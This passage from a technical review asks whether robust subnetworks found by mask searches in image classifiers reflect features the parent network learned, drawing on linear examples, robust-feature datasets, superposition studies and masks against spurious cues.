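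Limiting the mask to fewer bits seems the most promising control, because a small enough mask can't hold a robust classifier and has to rely on the parent. Fu and colleagues partly did this in random networks by masking larger blocks of weights. Masks over whole kernels still gave fairly robust subnetworks. Their ResNet-18 has about 1.2 million kernels, so a mask that keeps 5% of them holds roughly 360,000 bits, a ninth of what a mask over single weights holds. Masks over whole channels, which hold at most a few thousand bits, failed.

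Walter and colleagues' experiment hints at how a standardly trained parent would perform when the search has so little freedom. They adjusted whole channels instead of using masks, but the standardly trained parent far outdid the random one. Both readings may therefore be right, for masks of different sizes. Measuring robust accuracy at many mask sizes in standardly trained and random versions of the same network would test this, as Cao and colleagues did for accuracy in pretrained BERT. Each mask entry could control a random group of weights, so that the shape of the blocks doesn't affect the result. If the trained parent did better at small sizes, the gap would measure how much robustness it contributes. Sehwag and colleagues' subnetwork with 43.5% robust accuracy is at the large end of this range, since its mask kept half of 15.3 million weights, the share that gives a search the most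 freedom.

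## Do robust features sit beside fragile ones in an ordinary network?

A simple linear classifier can show how a network could contain a robust feature and still fail under attack. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes data for which this happens. Each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1. One input, $x_1$, equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. If there are 900 other inputs, each with mean $0.1y$ and standard deviation 1, any one has the correct sign only 54% of the time. Their average has the correct sign 99.9% of the time because most of the noise cancels.

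Now consider the classifier that predicts the sign of

$$0.05\,x_1 + \frac{1}{900}\sum_{i=2}^{901} x_i.$$

If the label is +1 and $x_1$ is correct, this total is about 0.15, give or take 0.03. If $x_1$ is wrong, it is about 0.05. Overall the classifier is right 99.7% of the time. An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.2 can lower the average of the 900 inputs from 0.1 to −0.1, but can lower $x_1$ only from 1 to 0.8. The total then becomes 0.04 − 0.1 = −0.06, and accuracy falls to about 3%.

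A mask that keeps only the connection from $x_1$ gives 95% accuracy with or without the attack, because a change of 0.2 can't reverse the sign of $x_1$. The robust feature was in the full classifier all along, with a positive weight, but the other inputs outweighed it. The mask doesn't even have to remove all of them (accuracies in per cent):

| Connections kept | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ and all 900 others | 99.7 | 3.4 |
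| $x_1$ and 450 others | 97.5 | 31.9 |
| $x_1$ and 180 others | 95.1 | 86.5 |
| $x_1$ only | 95.0 | 95.0 |

Training for clean accuracy would make the classifier rely on $x_1$ even less. The best weight on $x_1$ would be about 0.016, which gives 99.95% clean accuracy and 0.4% robust accuracy.

No classifier can be both robust and highly accurate on these data. After the attack, an example with label +1 and a correct $x_1$ looks just like an unattacked example with label −1 and a wrong $x_1$. A classifier can't get both examples right, and a correct $x_1$ is 19 times as common as a wrong one. Tsipras and colleagues prove that robust accuracy is therefore at most 19 times the clean error rate, so 95% robust accuracy requires at least 5% clean error.

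They found a similar pattern in linear classifiers for handwritten digits. Standard training produced a robust classifier when it used only the pixels that correlated well with the label. Adding less correlated pixels raised clean accuracy but reduced robustness.

### The same subnetwork without training

We can randomize the classifier by giving each of the 900 weights a random sign and replacing the connection from $x_1$ with five parallel ones, each with a weight of +0.05 or −0.05 at random. Averaged over many draws, the full classifier is right half the time on clean inputs and less than 2% of the time under attack. But with probability 31/32, at least one of the five connections is positive, and a mask that keeps one positive connection from $x_1$ and nothing else leaves a subnetwork with 95% robust accuracy.

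This subnetwork makes the same predictions as the one from the trained classifier. Training had already made $x_1$ count positively in that classifier, whereas in the random network the search used the labels to choose a positive connection over a negative one. Because the resulting subnetworks look the same, finding one doesn't by itself show what the parent network learned in training. That requires examining the parent before deleting anything.

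### Features that appear only after deletion

The parent is easy to examine when it is a linear classifier, because the inputs are the features and deleting one connection leaves the others unchanged. A deep network is harder to examine because deleting an early connection changes what every unit downstream of it computes.

Suppose a hidden unit computes $r + 3f$, where $r$ is robust and an attacker can switch $f$ from +1 to −1. With $r = 1$, the attack moves the unit from 4 to −2. Deleting the connection from $f$ makes the unit compute $r$, a robust feature that no unit in the parent network computed. But if the parent also has a unit that computes $-r + 3f$, subtracting it from the first gives $2r$, so a later layer could recover the robust feature without any deletions.

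We could say that a parent network already has a robust feature if some simple combination of its unchanged units still predicts the label under attack. *A Theoretical Perspective on Subnetwork Contributions to Adversarial Robustness* (Craig, Andle and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar definition for the first few layers of a network, calling them "semirobust" if some function of their output stays correlated with the label under attack. Allowing any function is too permissive here, because if the early layers lose no information about the image, that function could be a complete robust classifier, and even random layers would pass. Restricting it to a weighted sum would make the test more informative.

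### How the three accounts fare

According to the absence account, no subset of an ordinary network's connections computes a robust feature. This is hard to reconcile with the certified accuracy of one of Sehwag and colleagues' subnetworks. The certification covers only small perturbations, so the account could still hold for larger ones, but that seems unlikely because Liu and colleagues found subsets of random connections that withstand AutoAttack at 8/255.

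If standardly trained networks contain robust features that are outweighed by fragile ones, standard training should make robust subnetworks easier to find, and a crude selection among existing features should be enough. Walter and colleagues' experiment fits this account well, since adjusting whole channels worked far better in a standardly trained network than in a random one. Fu and colleagues' mask searches are evidence against it, since the subnetworks they found in random networks were more robust than those they found in standardly trained ones.

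The loss of clean accuracy is harder to interpret. In the linear example the mask lowers accuracy by less than 5 points, whereas Sehwag and colleagues' robust subnetwork probably lost about 20. But the size of the loss depends on the data. In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) analyse linear classifiers whose inputs fall into blocks that differ in usefulness and robustness. They find that defending a classifier against attacks in some directions doesn't reduce its accuracy, while defending it in others does. A large loss therefore doesn't rule out robust features in the parent network, since they might just be much less informative than the fragile ones.

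The raw-material account predicts that the parent's training makes little difference. It easily explains why searches succeed in random networks. It can also explain the poorer results from standardly trained parents if training leaves weights that are less suitable for recombining, for example because many are close to zero. But it can't explain the large advantage of the trained network in Walter and colleagues' experiment.

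The two accounts are compatible if a standardly trained network has some robust features, but too few to affect a search that can build robust features from individual connections.

None of the accounts covers the "adversarial bugs", or blind spots, that *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* describes. A mask could remove such a bug without changing the balance between robust and fragile features.

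### Robust features in the data

Ordinary images contain robust features that standard training can pick up, whether or not an ordinary network learns them. Ilyas and colleagues showed this by changing the training images. They trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10. For each training image $x$, they altered an unrelated image until its activations in the robust network's last hidden layer matched those of $x$, then gave it the label of $x$. Features that the robust network uses should then predict the label, while other features should come from the unrelated image and so not predict it.

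They trained a new network on these images in the standard way and tested it on ordinary images. The perturbation limits here apply to the length of the whole perturbation. A limit of 0.5 is fairly small, since changing every colour value by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74. The results, in per cent, were:

| Training | Clean | Robust, limit 0.25 | Robust, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
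| Standard, images matched to a robust network | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Standard, images matched to a standard network | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |

The 48.2% held up against attacks with up to 2,500 PGD steps and a different loss. So standard training can produce a fairly robust network if the fragile features no longer predict the label. But an adversarially trained network determined which features were preserved, much as attacked images guide a mask search. The experiment shows that standard training can learn robust features, but it doesn't show that a network trained on the original images has learned them.

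The third row is more informative about ordinary networks. Ilyas and colleagues report that the images matched to a standard network mostly still looked like the unrelated images they started from. Changes that hardly affected the picture could apparently move most of the network's last-layer activations to the values of a different image. If many of those units had been robust, matching them should have required visible changes. A few robust units could still have gone unmatched, because the procedure minimized only the total difference.

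In another experiment, they made the robust and fragile features of each training image indicate different classes. They perturbed each image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to the next class in a fixed order, then gave it that label. For example, a picture of a cat perturbed towards "deer" was labelled "deer". A new network could learn these labels from the fragile features, which indicated a deer, or from the robust ones, by learning to call anything that looks like a cat a deer. Given an ordinary picture of a cat, a network that had learned from the fragile features would answer "cat", while one that had learned from the robust features would answer "deer".

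The new network assigned 43.7% of ordinary test images to their true class, which the fragile features indicate, and 16.2% to the next class, which the robust features indicate. The other eight classes made up the remaining 40.1%, about 5% each. The next class was therefore about three times as common as the average other wrong answer. This suggests that the network learned both kinds of features and relied more on the fragile ones, as the outweighing account would predict. But the perturbation may not have erased all the fragile features of the original class, and any that remained would also have pointed to the next class.

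When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with a robust network instead, the proportions reversed. The new network chose the true class 5.8% of the time and the next class 65.5%. Standard training evidently does learn robust features when the fragile ones are much less useful for predicting the label.

### What standard training learns

In the linear example, the robust feature is supplied as an input, so the example can't show whether a deep network learns such features. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, study a network that has to learn its features. Each image consists of patches. A few contain a strong robust feature of the class, such as a cat's ear, and many contain a weak fragile one, such as a faint texture. The network has two layers and applies the same filters to every patch.

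They prove that standard training learns mainly the fragile features, whereas adversarial training suppresses these and strengthens the robust ones. They also report supporting experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The proof requires the fragile feature to appear in enough patches to outweigh the robust feature's greater strength. Early in training, a filter's response grows with the cube of its input, so which feature it learns depends roughly on the sum of each feature's cubed strengths over all patches. If the robust feature is five times as strong as the fragile one and appears in two patches, its sum is 2 × 125 = 250, so the fragile feature must appear in far more than 250 patches for the proof to apply. This is possible but demanding, since a small filter fits into a CIFAR-10 image in about 1,000 positions.

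If ordinary networks work this way, they learn hardly any robust features, but a mask search could still find a robust subnetwork. In Li and Li's model, each feature corresponds to a single coordinate of a patch, and each filter starts with a small random weight on every coordinate, including the robust ones. A mask could keep a positive weight on a robust coordinate and delete the large weights that training had put on the fragile ones. This would produce a robust classifier from weights that training had barely changed, as the raw-material account predicts.

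The distinction between the accounts is less clear in very wide networks. In the neural tangent kernel regime, training hardly changes a network's features and essentially only reweights them. Any robust feature in the trained network was therefore already present at random initialization, and standard training gave it too little weight. Tsilivis and Kempe studied adversarial attacks in this regime in 2022, and Li and Li cite their work as part of the empirical evidence for dividing features into robust and fragile ones. The networks in the mask searches are much narrower than this regime requires, and their features change during training.

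### Features that share neurons

So far, a feature has been either robust or fragile. Recent work on *superposition* suggests that the same feature can be either, depending on how the network stores it. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has neurons, by giving them overlapping directions in the space of activations. If feature $j$ has direction $v_j$ and activation $a_j$, then reading it off gives

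$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small on natural images because few features are active at once. But if 100 other features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.1, an attacker who changes each of them by 0.05 in the harmful direction shifts the reading by 0.5.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small networks that had to identify which of several classes had the most evidence. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples. When it had fewer, attacks succeeded and closely followed the direction predicted from the overlaps between features. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

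This matters for mask searches because deleting connections can change the overlaps. If a mask removed 80 of the 100 interfering features in the example, the same attack would shift the reading by only 0.1. Feature $j$ would have become robust, even though it was already in the parent network and the mask added nothing to it. The outweighing account would be roughly right about where the feature came from, but the parent would contain no robust feature to detect.

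It is unclear how much of an ordinary network's fragility comes from superposition. Stevinson and colleagues also attacked image transformers and compared each attack's effect on the classes with the effect predicted from the overlaps between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when they squeezed the final representation into two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten. Without squeezing, it was 0.14 at the lowest weight decay they tried and rose to 0.79 at the highest. So overlap in the last layer explains little about attacks on a typical CIFAR-10 classifier. Overlap in earlier layers might explain more, but testing this would first require identifying the features in those layers.

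In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. In toy models that compress 100 features into 20 neurons, they found that more superposition made the models more vulnerable, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet-18, they could test only whether adversarial training reduced superposition, which they measured indirectly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cautions that the attack formula from the toy models does not by itself show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

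*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) gives the most direct picture of robust features beside fragile ones. Elimadi used the same kind of toy model but decided in advance which features were robust, giving thirty robust features large values and seventy fragile ones small values. The standardly trained model represented all 100 features at two of the four sparsity levels tested. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the seventy fragile features at every level.

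However, the design made this outcome likely. The attack could change an input by up to a tenth of the average input length. At the highest sparsity level, that is roughly 1, or about five times the largest value a weak feature could take. The model's only task was also to reconstruct its input, which favors keeping as many features as fit, whereas a classifier can discard features it doesn't need.

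In real classifiers, adversarial training doesn't always remove features. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimated how many neurons a layer would need to represent its features without interference. In small networks, adversarial training as much as doubled this number for two-class tasks and reduced it by up to 60% for ten-class tasks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a pairing used in many of the mask searches, the number fell in the early layers and rose sharply in the later ones. If this measure is a good guide, adversarial training does more to a ResNet-18 than remove its fragile features. A mask might also produce new features by deleting early connections.

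### Masks against misleading cues

Researchers have also used masks to find features that remain predictive when the data changes, rather than when an input is attacked. If most training pictures of camels show a desert, a classifier may learn to recognize deserts and fail on camels standing on grass. Here the animal's shape is the *invariant* feature and the background is the *spurious* one. These correspond loosely to robust and fragile features.

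In *Out of Spuriousity*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) froze the weights of trained image classifiers and learned masks that select subnetworks less influenced by spurious features. They didn't need labels for those features because the trained network already grouped images by them. For example, the last hidden layer of a network trained only to recognize blond hair also separated people by gender, age and whether they had a beard. Le and colleagues located such groups automatically, then trained the mask to move images in the same group apart and images of the same class together. On three datasets, the subnetworks did better on the hardest groups of images than other methods that use no group labels.

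They conclude that a fully trained network contains a subnetwork that uses only invariant features. The search alone doesn't establish this, because the mask might have assembled those features, as the random linear classifier shows. High accuracy on the hardest groups also doesn't prove that a subnetwork uses no spurious features.

Le and colleagues note that Zhang and colleagues used the same masking technique in 2021 to look for subnetworks of a pretrained model that work on data from a different distribution. Liu, Meng and colleagues provide better evidence about what training contributes. They compared subnetworks from two BERT models and found better ones in the model trained on the biased task than in the one that was only pretrained.

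These studies make it plausible that a network can learn one feature, rely mostly on another, and do better once a mask removes the second. But they provide little evidence about resistance to attacks. A subnetwork that ignores the desert may still misclassify a camel when an attacker adjusts the pixels, because its shape detectors can be fragile. Spurious features also stop working when the data change, whereas fragile features keep predicting the label on new images until someone attacks. Clean training images therefore include no examples on which the network's fragile features fail, but biased training data often include a few camels on grass, which can lead the network to learn the camel's shape.

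Le and colleagues could also see the spurious groups in the parent network before they deleted anything. The closest equivalent for robust subnetworks comes from Fu and colleagues, who measured how much random noise disturbs the parent's last convolutional layer, but not whether any of its features still predicted the label under attack.
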